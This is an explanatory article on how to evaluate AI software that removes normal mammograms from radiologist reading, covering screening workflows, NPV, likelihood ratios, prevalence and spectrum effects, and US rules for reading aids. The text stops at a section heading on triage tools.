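# Measuring AI Rule-Out Devices in Mammography Screening

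## Screening mammography and what a rule-out device changes

Screening mammography uses X-ray images to look for breast cancer in women who have no symptoms. Health services offer it because breast cancer is easier to treat when found early. England screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 (NHS England, *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high*, 2026), and the United States performs about 40 million mammograms a year (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, 2023). Nearly all of these exams are normal, but a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in medical images) reads every one, and in most of Europe two do.

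A rule-out device is artificial intelligence (AI) software that labels some screening exams normal, so that no radiologist reads them. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced the first European certificate for such a device.

### From the images to a diagnosis

Programmes differ in whom they invite and how often. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (July 2026 version) recommend mammography for women aged 50 to 69 and suggest screening every two years. England invites women every three years from age 50 up to their 71st birthday.

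The standard exam takes two images of each breast, one from above and one at a slant from the side. Many American clinics now use tomosynthesis instead, which takes X-rays from several angles and rebuilds the breast as a stack of thin slices. How the images are read depends mostly on the country. In the United States, one radiologist reads the exam and decides whether anything on it needs a closer look, a practice called single reading.

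Most European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists judge the same exam independently. When they disagree, either they discuss the case until they agree (consensus) or a third reader decides (arbitration). In Norway, each reader scores each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer), and a score of 2 or more from either reader sends the exam to a consensus meeting. In Germany, if either reader finds the exam suspicious, both readers discuss it in a conference with a head radiologist.

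These meetings mostly serve to limit the number of women recalled for further tests. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* covers 401,682 women screened in England. Among women at their first screen, the first reader would have recalled 9.6% and the second reader 8.9%, but after arbitration the figure was 7.5%. Among women who had attended before, it fell from 3.9% and 3.6% to 3.0%. Readers flag a far larger share of women at first screens than at later ones, probably in part because there are no older images for comparison.

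A recall means calling a woman back for further tests, such as extra X-ray views, ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging. For most women, these tests find no sign of cancer. Otherwise, a doctor takes a small tissue sample, called a biopsy, for a laboratory to examine. The largest prospective study of this path, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women through 12 screening sites in Germany. (Some of the team work for Vara, whose software the sites were using.) Out of every 1,000 women, the sites recalled about 42, took biopsies from about 10 and found cancer in 6.2.

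A cancer diagnosed after a recall is a screen-detected cancer. The other 958 women in each 1,000 get a normal result and are not contacted until their next invitation. A few of them turn out to have cancer that the readers overlooked, that was not yet visible, or that had not yet developed. If it is diagnosed before the next scheduled screen, usually because the woman notices a symptom, it is an interval cancer. For the Norwegian programme, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) counted cancers as interval cancers if they appeared within 24 months of a negative screen, or between 6 and 24 months after a recall that had found nothing.

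The American counterpart to these figures is a set of national benchmarks. Lee, Abraham and colleagues (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, drew on 458,175 tomosynthesis exams from 2011 to 2018 and linked them to cancer registries. Side by side, the three countries look like this:

| Per 1,000 exams | United States, one reader | Germany, two readers | Norway, two readers |
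|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 83 | 42 | 32 |
| Women biopsied | 14 | 10 | not given |
| Screen-detected cancers | 5.8 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Cancers that surfaced after the screen | 0.8 within 12 months | not given | 1.8 within 24 months |

American radiologists recall about twice as many women as German radiologists and more than twice as many as Norwegian ones, but find about the same number of cancers. The populations and equipment differ, so the table doesn't show which reading system is better. A device that spares women needless recalls can help more where recalls are common. England's detection rate, 9.0 per 1,000, is higher than that of any of the three countries. This may be partly because England's longer gap between screens leaves more time for cancers to develop.

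### Where the reading time goes

Radiologists spend almost all of their reading time on exams without cancer, mostly because so few of the women screened have it. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* reports median reading times from an Oslo screening trial: 25 seconds for an ordinary digital mammogram that every reader scored as normal, and 88 seconds for one on which the reader caught a cancer. If screening finds cancer in six of every 1,000 women, one reader working at those speeds would need about seven hours for the other 994 exams and nine minutes for the six.

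This is the time that a rule-out device could free, though the saving is smaller than the count of exams suggests, because the easiest exams are also the quickest. The German software put a "normal" tag on 59% of the exams that radiologists read with its help. They still read them, in 39 seconds on average, compared with 67 seconds for the rest. By that measure the tagged 59% of exams took up about 46% of the reading time. (The readers could see the tag, which may have hurried them along, so the true share could be somewhat higher.)

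Reading exams is also only part of a radiologist's job. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated that reading makes up 42% of the work that screening creates for Norwegian radiologists, and 9% of all their work at the breast centres. Assessing recalled women, at about an hour each, takes nearly as long in total as reading all the exams. They calculated that a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would take up more radiologist time than the programme would save by replacing one of its two readers with AI. Estimates of workload therefore have to include recall assessments as well as readings.

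### Four outcomes for 1,000 women

To judge any screening test, researchers compare its result with the truth, as far as they can establish it. The result is positive or negative, and the woman has cancer or does not, which gives four combinations. In the American benchmarks a positive result means, in essence, that the radiologist recalled the woman, and the truth is whether a cancer diagnosis followed within 12 months and before her next screen. Scaled down from the tomosynthesis exams to 1,000 women, the counts are:

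| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 5.8 true positives | 77.6 false positives | 83.4 |
| Not recalled | 0.8 false negatives | 915.8 true negatives | 916.6 |
| Total | 6.6 | 993.4 | 1,000 |

A true positive is a woman with cancer whom the radiologist recalled. A false positive is a woman without cancer who was recalled and went through unnecessary worry and extra tests. A false negative is a woman with cancer who received a normal result. A true negative is a woman without cancer who received a normal result, and this is by far the largest group.

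Three measures follow directly from the table.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of women with cancer whom the test calls positive: true positives divided by all women with cancer. Here that is 5.8 / 6.6, or 87.4% from the unrounded counts.
- **Specificity** is the share of women without cancer whom the test calls negative: true negatives divided by all women without cancer. Here that is 915.8 / 993.4, or 92.2%.
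- **Prevalence** is the share of all the women who have cancer, here 6.6 / 1,000, or 0.66%.

Sensitivity is calculated only from the first column, women with cancer, and specificity only from the second, women without it. Because the second column is about 150 times larger, a small change in specificity changes the results of far more women than a large change in sensitivity. A change of one percentage point in specificity affects about ten of every 1,000 women screened, while the same change in sensitivity affects about one woman with cancer in every 15,000 screened.

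The same four cells allow a comparison of single and double reading. The European Commission's 2019 evidence review for its guidelines pooled three studies and estimated that, among 1,000 women of whom seven have cancer, two readers find six of the cancers and produce 40 false positives, while one reader finds five and produces 50. The false-positive estimate is uncertain, because when the reviewers compared recall outcomes across four cohort studies, double reading produced about 8% more false positives, with a margin of error that included no difference. The three accuracy studies also date from the era of X-ray film. The Commission's experts still conditionally recommend double reading over single reading.

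These measures are less precise than their decimal places suggest, because who counts as having cancer depends on the length of follow-up. In Norway, the sensitivity of double reading was 76.7% if every interval cancer counts as a miss, more than ten points below the American figure. But the Norwegian count covered 24 months and the American one 12, and longer follow-up finds more cancers, including some that no reader could have seen at screening. The difference therefore doesn't show that one American radiologist detects cancer better than two Norwegian ones.

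Prevalence likewise depends on which cancers are counted. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) covers 115,973 women from five British screening services. Screening found cancer in 876 of them, or 7.6 per 1,000. For the same women and images, adding the 336 interval cancers raises the figure to 10.5, and adding the 789 cancers found at the next screen raises it to 17.3.

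The table also counts every cancer equally, so missing an aggressive tumour and missing one that would never have caused harm each add one false negative. About 19% of the cancers in the German study were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and NHS England warns that screening leads to treatment for some slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm.

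### What changes when software removes exams

Fan and colleagues, most of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, describe the workflow with and without the device. Without it, every exam enters the radiologist's queue and proceeds as described above, from reading to a normal result or a recall. With it, the software analyses the images first and gives each exam a score. If the score is low, the woman gets a normal result and her images never enter the queue. All other exams go to one or more radiologists.

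A threshold, also called the operating point, separates the two groups. In the Norwegian study, the AI score ranged from 0 to 1, with higher scores indicating greater suspicion of cancer. Exams below the threshold are called ruled-out or AI-negative, and exams above it are called retained. The rule-out rate is the share of all exams that the device removes. At a rule-out rate of 70%, the device would remove 700 of 1,000 exams and retain 300, so a programme with double reading would need 600 initial readings instead of 2,000.

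Raising a rule-out device's score threshold saves more reading but leaves more cancers among the exams that nobody would read. Hovda and colleagues ranked just over a million exams by score and tried several cut-offs. The lowest-scoring half contained 21 of the 5,977 screen-detected cancers, and the lowest-scoring 90% contained 423.

A woman whose exam is retained goes through the same steps as before. A woman whose exam is ruled out skips every step after the score, including the consensus meeting, the recall and the biopsy. If she has no cancer but a radiologist would have recalled her, the device prevents a false alarm. If she has a cancer that a radiologist would have seen, she receives a normal result and the cancer goes undetected. If she has a cancer that the radiologist would also have missed, the device makes no difference to her, but a count of cancers among ruled-out exams would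 still include hers.

Telling these women apart requires knowing what a radiologist would have decided, but no radiologist read their exams. This is the main difference from AI tools that mark suspicious areas for a reader or replace one of two readers, where at least one person still looks at the images. It also becomes harder to learn whether a woman has cancer. When a programme recalls her, follow-up tests usually give an answer soon afterwards. When software rules out her exam, it removes the reading that used to find some of these cancers, so the programme may learn nothing until she notices a symptom or returns for her next screen, two or three years later in much of Europe.

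From the first day, a programme that adopts a rule-out device can count the readings it saves, and its recall rate will soon fall if the device removes exams that radiologists would have recalled. Neither figure measures what happened to the women whose images went unread. Once nobody reads AI-negative exams, the programme needs other numbers to determine whether women are safer, as safe or less safe than before.

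## Sensitivity, negative predictive value and negative likelihood ratio of the device alone

The simplest way to test a rule-out device is to run it on past screening exams and compare its labels with what later happened to the women. The calculation doesn't use any radiologist's decisions. The numbers below assume that we know which women had cancer, though establishing that is a separate problem. The result is a two-by-two table like the one for American radiologists, with "retained" in place of "recalled" and "ruled out" in place of "not recalled".

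Suppose that 100,000 women attend screening and 700 of them have cancer. This rate is close to that seen in American practice. AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans* reports 25 cancers diagnosed within a year of 3,468 tomosynthesis exams, or 7.2 per 1,000. Suppose also that a hypothetical device has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
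|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 665 | 39,720 | 40,385 |
| Ruled out | 35 | 59,580 | 59,615 |
| Total | 700 | 99,300 | 100,000 |

The negative predictive value (NPV) is the probability that a woman in the "ruled out" row is in fact free of cancer:

NPV = true negatives / (true negatives + false negatives) = 59,580 / 59,615 = 99.94%

The false omission rate is the probability that she has cancer after all:

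False omission rate = 1 − NPV = 35 / 59,615 = 0.059%

That comes to 0.59 cancers per 1,000 ruled-out exams, or one woman in about 1,700.

The negative likelihood ratio (LR−) compares how often the device rules out women with cancer and women without it:

LR− = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.05 / 0.60 = 0.083

A woman with cancer is one-twelfth as likely to be labeled "ruled out" as a woman without cancer. An LR− of 0 would mean that the device never gives this label to a woman with cancer, and an LR− of 1 would mean that the label gives no information about whether a woman has cancer.

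### How the measures fit together

The link between LR− and NPV is easiest to see in odds, which divide the number of women with cancer by the number without it (a probability divides by the total). Before the device runs, the odds of cancer are 700 to 99,300, or 1 to 142. The device rules out 5% of the 700 and 60% of the 99,300, so among ruled-out women the odds are 35 to 59,580, or 1 to 1,702. The ratio has shrunk by a factor of 0.05 / 0.60, which is the LR−. In general:

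odds of cancer after a negative result = odds of cancer before the test × LR−

Doctors call these the post-test and pre-test odds. To get the NPV for any prevalence p, write out the two cells of the "ruled out" row as shares of everyone screened:

NPV = specificity × (1 − p) / [specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p]

Dividing top and bottom by specificity × p gives the shorter form that Fan and colleagues use, NPV = Q / (LR− + Q), where Q = (1 − p) / p is the number of women without cancer for each woman with it. Here Q is 142. The formula shows that NPV depends on just two things, the LR− and the prevalence, and that sensitivity and specificity affect it only through their combination in the LR−. (All thresholds with the same LR− therefore have the same NPV in a given population, which becomes useful when weighing lost cancers against avoided recalls.)

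When a disease is as rare as breast cancer is in screening, odds and probabilities are nearly the same, so the false omission rate is roughly the prevalence times the LR−. With a prevalence of 7 per 1,000 and an LR− of 0.083, this gives 0.58 per 1,000, and the exact figure is 0.59.

### The same NPV with three times the missed cancers

Ruling out 60,000 exams at random would give an NPV of 99.3%, not far below the device's 99.94%. About 420 of those women would have cancer, the same proportion as in the whole group, and the other 59,580 would not. The comparison below adds a more cautious device, with a sensitivity of 98.33% and a specificity of 20%.

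| In 100,000 women, 700 with cancer | Sensitivity 95%, specificity 60% | Random removal of 60% | Sensitivity 98.33%, specificity 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams ruled out | 59,615 | 60,000 | 19,872 |
| Cancers among them | 35 | 420 | 12 |
| NPV | 99.94% | 99.30% | 99.94% |
| Cancers per 1,000 ruled-out exams | 0.59 | 7.0 | 0.59 |
| LR− | 0.083 | 1 | 0.083 |

Random removal misses 12 times as many cancers as the first device, but its NPV is only 0.64 percentage points lower. Its LR− of 1 makes clear that removal is unrelated to whether cancer is present.

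The two devices have the same LR− and NPV, so a woman has the same risk of cancer whichever device rules out her exam. Across the programme, however, one device rules out three times as many exams as the other and misses three times as many cancers. NPV and LR− describe the risk to each ruled-out woman, but the total number of missed cancers is one minus the sensitivity, multiplied by the number of women with cancer.

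Specificity sets the workload saved. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, give the rule-out rate as

rule-out rate = (1 − p) × specificity + p × (1 − sensitivity)

and point out that when p is very small this is approximately the specificity. In the constructed cohort the first device has a specificity of 60% and a rule-out rate of 59.6%.

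Studies don't always report a sensitivity that fits these formulas. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 tomosynthesis exams in which AI triage could have cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. The remaining 97.3% can't be used as the sensitivity in the LR− formula because it leaves out interval cancers. A device will probably rule out a larger share of those, since radiologists couldn't see many of them either.

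NPV is also an average over everyone the device rules out, from the women with the lowest scores to those just under the threshold. Mastrianni and colleagues tested a publicly available algorithm on 390 images from Emory University in Atlanta, 119 of them with cancer. At one threshold it had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 50%, and at a higher one 72.3% and 70%. Applied to the constructed cohort, the higher threshold would miss 194 cancers, or 2.8 per 1,000 ruled-out exams, giving an NPV of 99.7%. But among the roughly 19,950 extra women it rules out, 89 have cancer. That is 4.5 per 1,000, more than half the risk of a woman picked at random. The test set was small and counted images instead of women, so these figures are rough, but with any score that ranks cancers better than chance, each extra batch of exams tends to be riskier than the last. A programme that wants to raise its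 threshold should look at the cancers in the added batch as well as the new NPV.

### How prevalence moves the NPV

Researchers often add extra cancer cases to a test set because ordinary screening exams include very few. This doesn't bias sensitivity or specificity as long as the added cases resemble those found in screening, but it substantially lowers the NPV. The next table applies the constructed device, with its LR− of 0.083, at the prevalence of three real test sets. Mastrianni and colleagues used the Emory images and a Dutch set in which 75 of 150 women had cancer. The third set, from a competition run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), appears in Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*.

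| Test set | Share with cancer | NPV if exams are removed at random | NPV of the constructed device | Rule-out rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed screening cohort | 0.7% | 99.3% | 99.94% | 60% |
| RSNA competition exams | 4.1% | 95.9% | 99.6% | 58% |
| Emory test images | 30.5% | 69.5% | 96.5% | 43% |
| Dutch reader study | 50% | 50% | 92.3% | 33% |

The device is the same in every row. An enriched test set gives it a lower NPV than screening would and understates how much reading it would save.

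We can therefore infer from a published NPV what kind of test set produced it. At the RSNA's 2026 conference, researchers presented an AI system that sorts mammograms into a rule-in zone, a rule-out zone and an uncertain zone in which radiologists should rely on their own judgement. It is a reading aid, so a radiologist still sees every exam. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 95% and an NPV of 94.6% with this system, compared with 73.3% and 71.1% with standard AI, and 61.7% and 66.4% with no AI.

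An NPV of 94.6% would be alarming in a screening programme, because 54 of every 1,000 women given a normal result would have cancer, several times the rate in the whole screened population. The share of women in the test set who had cancer can be estimated from the odds before the test, which equal the odds after it divided by the LR−. The odds after a negative result were 5.4 to 94.6, or 0.057, and the LR− was 0.05 divided by the specificity, so the odds before the test were 1.14 times the specificity. Hall's article gives no specificity, but it can't be above 100%, so at most 53% of the women had cancer. If the specificity was 80%, the share was 48%. The same calculation gives 55% for standard AI and 51% for unaided reading, so roughly half the test set must have had cancer. The article's summary line puts the sensitivity at 93%, which would lower the ceiling to 45%. For the prevalence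 to have been 0.7%, the system would have had to flag more than 99% of the healthy women.

If half the women had cancer, the odds before the test were 1, and the LR− equals the odds afterwards: 0.057 with the new system and 0.51 without AI. In a screening population with seven cancers per 1,000, these ratios would give NPVs of 99.96% and 99.64%. The gap of 28 percentage points at the conference would shrink to about a third of a point, although the risk after a negative result would still be about nine times higher without the system. This conversion is shaky because the cases were probably harder than those in ordinary screening. The unaided readers found only 61.7% of the cancers, compared with 87.4% in the American benchmarks.

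Low prevalence raises a device's NPV and makes the device look better than it is, just as high prevalence makes it look worse. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, a standalone AI system had a sensitivity of 67.1% and a specificity of 93.0%. It found 1.1 cancers per 1,000 exams, which implies that only about 1.6 women per 1,000 had cancer. Its NPV is therefore 99.94%, the same as the constructed device's, although the AI system misses a third of all cancers and the constructed device misses a twentieth.

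For this reason, it is better to report cancers per 1,000 ruled-out exams, alongside the prevalence, than to report NPV. The constructed device leaves 0.6 cancers per 1,000 ruled-out exams in a population with 7.0 per 1,000. The system in the breast density study would also leave about 0.6, but in a population with 1.6. Reporting both numbers makes the difference between the devices clear, and dividing the rate among ruled-out exams by the prevalence gives roughly the LR−.

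### A commercial system on 31,517 exams

A team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) published one of the largest comparisons of this kind in September 2025. According to *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (Imaging Technology News, 2025), the researchers took 26,693 digital mammograms and 4,824 tomosynthesis exams from 2010 to 2019, extracted the radiologists' original decisions from clinical reports, and used a state cancer registry to find cancers diagnosed within one year. They then ran a commercial AI system on the same exams. *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) identifies the system as Transpara 1.7.1, made by ScreenPoint Medical.

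Transpara classifies each exam as low, intermediate or elevated risk. Sensitivity and specificity depend on whether an intermediate result counts as positive or negative, so the team calculated them both ways. The table gives the results for digital mammography. The last two rows, and the specificity in the last column, are calculated from the published figures.

| | Radiologists | AI, intermediate counts as negative | AI, intermediate counts as positive |
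|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 88.6% | 74.4% | 94.0% |
| Specificity | 93.3% | 86.3% | about 59% |
| Exams called positive | 7.2% | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| NPV | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| LR− | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Cancers per 1,000 negative exams | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The values in the NPV row hardly differ. The published percentages and false-positive counts imply that just under 170 of the women had cancer, so removing exams at random would have given an NPV of 99.4%. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* correctly calls the system's NPV "near-perfect", but a far worse system would also have a near-perfect NPV.

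Counting intermediate exams as positive raises the NPV by a tenth of a percentage point and cuts the number of missed cancers from about 43 to about 10. The intermediate group made up about 28% of the exams and contained about 33 cancers, or 4.5 per 1,000, not much below the 6.3 per 1,000 in the whole cohort. A rule-out device that removed these exams along with the low-risk ones would save much more reading, but removing the intermediate exams would be only slightly better than removing exams at random.

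Both news reports stress that the AI had a higher "recall rate" than the radiologists, up to 41.8% against 7.2%. In a rule-out workflow, the 41.8% is the share of exams that would still go to a radiologist, who would then decide on recall, and the other 58.2% is the rule-out rate. A recall rate of 41.8% would make the software impractical if it decided by itself whom to call back. Hall also reports the team's worry that radiologists might feel pushed to recall every woman with an intermediate result. This applies to a rule-out device only if the radiologist reading the retained exams can see its scores.

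In the tomosynthesis group, the system rated 68.1% of exams as low risk. With intermediate exams counted as positive, its sensitivity was 89.2% and its NPV 99.8%. Using the rule-out rate as an approximation of specificity gives an LR− of about 0.16, which is worse than the 0.10 for digital mammography. The group had fewer than 5,000 exams, so there were too few cancers to tell whether the difference is real.

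Iris Chen and colleagues at UCLA concluded that radiologists could probably trust low-risk results "during their interpretations", which is a narrower claim than saying that nobody needs to read those exams. They based this conclusion partly on the cancers the AI missed, which were commonly small and had no microscopic spread to the lymph nodes. This counts in the system's favour, and neither NPV nor LR− reflects it. But the researchers were writing about annual screening, and many programmes leave two or three years between screens.

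### Why a higher NPV than the radiologists' proves little

The UCLA researchers described the AI's NPV as comparable to that of radiologists. When intermediate exams count as positive, the table above shows 0.6 cancers per 1,000 negative exams for the AI and 0.8 for radiologists. These figures do not by themselves show that such exams are at least as safe with the software as with a doctor.

The two NPVs are hard to compare because they describe different groups of women. The radiologists gave a negative result to about 93% of the women, including many with dense or confusing images, while the AI gave one only to the 58% whose exams were easiest for it to classify. Radiologists would also have a higher NPV if they could leave every difficult exam to someone else.

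The constructed cohort shows how misleading this comparison can be. Radiologists performing at the American benchmarks (sensitivity 87.4%, specificity 92.2%) would miss about 88 of the 700 cancers, or 0.96 per 1,000 women with a negative result. The device misses 0.59 per 1,000, so it appears safer. But if radiologists would have found 20 of the 35 cancers among the 59,615 women the device rules out, they would have missed only 15 in that group, or 0.25 per 1,000. The device would then miss more than twice as many cancers as radiologists among the women it rules out, despite its higher NPV.

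The figure of 20 is invented, but real devices rule out cancers that radiologists can see. In the Norwegian ranking of a million exams, the lowest-scoring half contained 21 cancers that radiologists had found. LR− has the same problem because it also describes each reader's own set of negative exams. A fair comparison requires the radiologists' decisions on the exams that the device removes.

### When the LR− changes as well

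The formula for LR− doesn't include prevalence, but an LR− measured in one population may not apply to another, because sensitivity and specificity depend on the mix of cases. Sensitivity is an average over the cancers in a test set, and large tumours are easier to detect than small ones. Specificity similarly depends on how normal the healthy women's images look. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable" for practical purposes but notes that there are exceptions, which matter in mammography.

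Statisticians call this variation the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, say that a test developed where disease is common will typically have a lower sensitivity and a higher specificity where disease is rare. A device undergoes this change when it moves from an enriched test set to a screening programme. If the constructed device's sensitivity fell from 95% to 90% in that move and its specificity rose from 60% to 65%, its LR− would rise from 0.083 to 0.154, and it would miss 70 cancers instead of 35. Its rule-out rate would also rise, which the programme might mistake for an improvement.

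Some such shifts do not change the risk after a negative result. Elie and Coste (2008), *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, used data from 1,781 women who had a cervical smear and a follow-up examination. Age affected the smear test's sensitivity or specificity but not its likelihood ratios, whereas the result of a human papillomavirus test affected the likelihood ratios too. The two parts of the LR− can change together and cancel out, but whether they do has to be measured in each group of women.

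*Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* (2025) tested Transpara on women at Mount Sinai in New York whose screening had led to a stereotactic biopsy, in which X-ray images guide the needle. With intermediate and elevated results counted as positive, sensitivity was 94.9%, almost the same as at UCLA, but specificity was only 24.4%, against about 59% at UCLA. The NPV was 95.5%. These figures imply that 18% to 19% of the women had cancer. At that prevalence, UCLA's LR− of 0.10 would have given an NPV of 97.7%. The rest of the drop in NPV came from the mix of women, which raised the LR− to 0.21. Those without cancer all had something on their images suspicious enough to need a biopsy, so the software seldom rated them as low risk. The software missed only two cancers, so the sensitivity is uncertain, and the two hospitals may have used different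 versions of it.

Breast density also affects accuracy, because dense tissue appears white on a mammogram, as tumours do, and can hide them. Mastrianni and colleagues divided a Swedish dataset into four density groups and measured a commercial system's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen exam with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. The AUC fell from 0.953 in the least dense breasts to 0.859 in the densest. Cancer prevalence was similar in every group (3.1% to 3.4% of exams), so it can't explain the drop. A single LR− for the whole population would probably overstate how much a negative result lowers the probability of cancer in women with dense breasts, and understate it for other women.

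AUC is no substitute for the LR−, however, because it summarises how well the score ranks exams across the whole scale, while a rule-out device depends on the lowest scores. Shafie and colleagues trained five versions of a model on the RSNA exams. In one version, they penalised the model for scoring cancers below or just above the rule-out threshold, and recalculated that threshold in every round of training. That version had the lowest AUC of the five, 0.714. But with thresholds chosen to keep at least 98% of cancers, it could rule out the most exams, 14.3%. The next best version, which had the same penalty but a fixed threshold during training, could rule out 9.9%.

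### How certain a false omission rate can be

A good device misses few cancers, so any estimate of its false omission rate is based on a small count. Shafie and colleagues therefore report an upper confidence bound along with the rule-out rate. The bound is the highest cancer rate at which a count as low as the observed one would have a 1% chance of occurring. They calculate it per exam rather than per image because images of the same woman are not independent evidence, and treating them as independent would make the bound misleadingly tight.

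Their model ruled out 19.7% of 4,797 exams from Newfoundland and Labrador, with an upper bound of 0.70% on the cancer rate in the ruled-out group. This is consistent with one missed cancer among about 950 ruled-out exams, or about one per 1,000, but the data can't exclude a rate of seven per 1,000. That rate would equal the prevalence in the constructed cohort, where it would mean the device was no better than removing exams at random. In the Newfoundland set, however, 25 of every 1,000 women had cancer, so even the upper bound is less than a third of the prevalence. On the RSNA exams, where prevalence was 41 per 1,000, the upper bounds were 10.6 and 12.8 per 1,000 at the two thresholds the team tried. They stress that the bound is not the share of all cancers missed.

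Larger cohorts make the estimates more precise, but only slowly. If a study of 100,000 women found 35 cancers among 59,615 ruled-out exams, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the false omission rate would still be twice the lower limit (about 0.82 versus 0.41 per 1,000). In a study the size of the American one, with 25 cancers, a device with 95% sensitivity would miss about one cancer on average, so a chance difference of one missed cancer would double its false omission rate or reduce it to zero.

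## Why second readers, reading aids and triage tools are measured differently

The constructed device gives low scores to 35 of the 700 cancers, and a radiologist would find 20 of those 35. The harm from these misses depends on who looks at the exam next. Clinics can use such software to mark suspicious spots for a radiologist, sort the worklist, replace one of two readers, choose which exams need only one reader, or remove exams from human reading altogether. A person still sees the images in every role except the last.

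In the example, a radiologist reading alone would miss 88 cancers, 15 among the low-scoring exams and 73 among the rest. In some roles, the software could help find some of those 73. For programmes with double reading, suppose also that a second radiologist would find three of the 15 missed cancers in the low-scoring exams.

| Role of the software | Who reads the 35 low-scoring exams | Cancers lost among the 35 | Usual endpoint |
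|---|---|---|---|
| Reading aid | The same radiologists as before | None, unless a missing mark reassures the reader | Change in the readers' accuracy |
| Triage tool | The same radiologists, later | None, but 20 found later | Accuracy of the software alone, and time to review |
| One of two readers | One radiologist | 3, plus any that arbitration dismisses | Noninferior detection and recall |
| Choosing exams for single reading | One radiologist | 3 | Noninferior detection and recall, and readings saved |
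| Rule-out device | Nobody | 20 in single reading, 23 in double reading | Missed cancers among unread exams |

### Reading aids

A reading aid shows its findings to the radiologist during the reading, usually as marks on the images with a score for how suspicious each one is. If it leaves a tumour unmarked, the radiologist still reads the whole exam and can recall the woman, so the 20 cancers should still be found. Some may be missed if the radiologist has come to assume that unmarked images are safe, which is known as automation bias. The marks may also draw attention to some of the 73 cancers that the radiologist would otherwise miss. The software's own sensitivity does not measure either effect, so researchers have to compare radiologists with and without the software.

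They usually do this in a multi-reader, multi-case study. Radiologists read the same set of past exams twice, once with the software and once without it, several weeks apart so that they forget the cases. Because every radiologist reads every exam both ways, differences in skill between radiologists and in difficulty between exams largely cancel out. The study needs many readers as well as many exams, because a tool that helps one radiologist may distract another, and the margin of error has to account for chance in which readers and exams were chosen.

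The American company DeepHealth ran such a study for its reading aid Saige-Dx, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in May 2022. According to *Saige-Dx*, a copy of the FDA record from the consulting firm Innolitics, 18 radiologists each read 240 tomosynthesis exams twice, at least four weeks apart, for a total of 8,640 readings. Of the 240 women, 100 had cancer, and the radiologists who first read their exams in ordinary practice had not recalled 33 of those 100. Two experienced breast specialists marked the position of every tumour, and a third settled their disagreements.

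The main result was a change in the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. To draw the curve, researchers need a suspicion score for every exam, from a radiologist or from software. They choose a cut-off, count every exam above it as positive, and calculate the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, which is one minus the specificity. They repeat this for every possible cut-off and plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate. Lowering the cut-off detects more cancers but also produces more false alarms, so the curve climbs from the bottom left corner of the graph to the top right. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a score that ranks every exam with cancer above every exam without cancer.

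With Saige-Dx, the readers' average AUC rose from 0.865 to 0.925, and each of the 18 readers improved. General radiologists gained more (0.826 to 0.911) than breast specialists (0.885 to 0.931). Average sensitivity increased by 8.8% and specificity by 0.9%, though the change in specificity could be due to chance.

The AUC suits this kind of study because it measures how well radiologists rank exams, separately from how readily they recall women. Two radiologists who rank exams equally well may recall women at different rates. The same radiologist may also recall more freely in an experiment, where 42% of the women have cancer and no patient is waiting for the answer. Comparing sensitivity alone would not show whether readers had become better at detecting cancer or were just recalling more women. An average can still hide worse performance on the cancers that the software leaves unmarked,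 since readers might improve on the ones it marks.

US regulators expect evidence of this kind. Two device categories in the federal regulations (eCFR) cover mammography reading aids. Section 892.2070 covers "medical image analyzers", which direct a clinician's attention to parts of an image. Section 892.2090 covers software that both detects and characterises findings, as Saige-Dx does. In both categories, the maker must show that the device improves its readers' performance. Under Section 892.2090, the maker must also test the software alone and use readers who match the intended users in training, certification and experience. The maker may enrich the test set only as far as needed to get enough cases of each important kind.

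Both sections list sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and likelihood ratios among the suitable measures. The same measures describe a rule-out device, but here they must show that the radiologist's decisions improve. Both definitions also exclude software that replaces the radiologist's review.

Later versions of a reading aid can reach the market without a new reader study. For a Saige-Dx update that the FDA (2026) cleared in June, DeepHealth tested only the software. It had to show that the AUC was noninferior (no worse by more than a preset margin) when the test set of 2,425 exams included images from an additional manufacturer's machines. A second test, on 684 women, compared the software's performance with and without their earlier exams. Testing only the software is reasonable for such an update because the radiologist's role stays the same.

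### Triage tools

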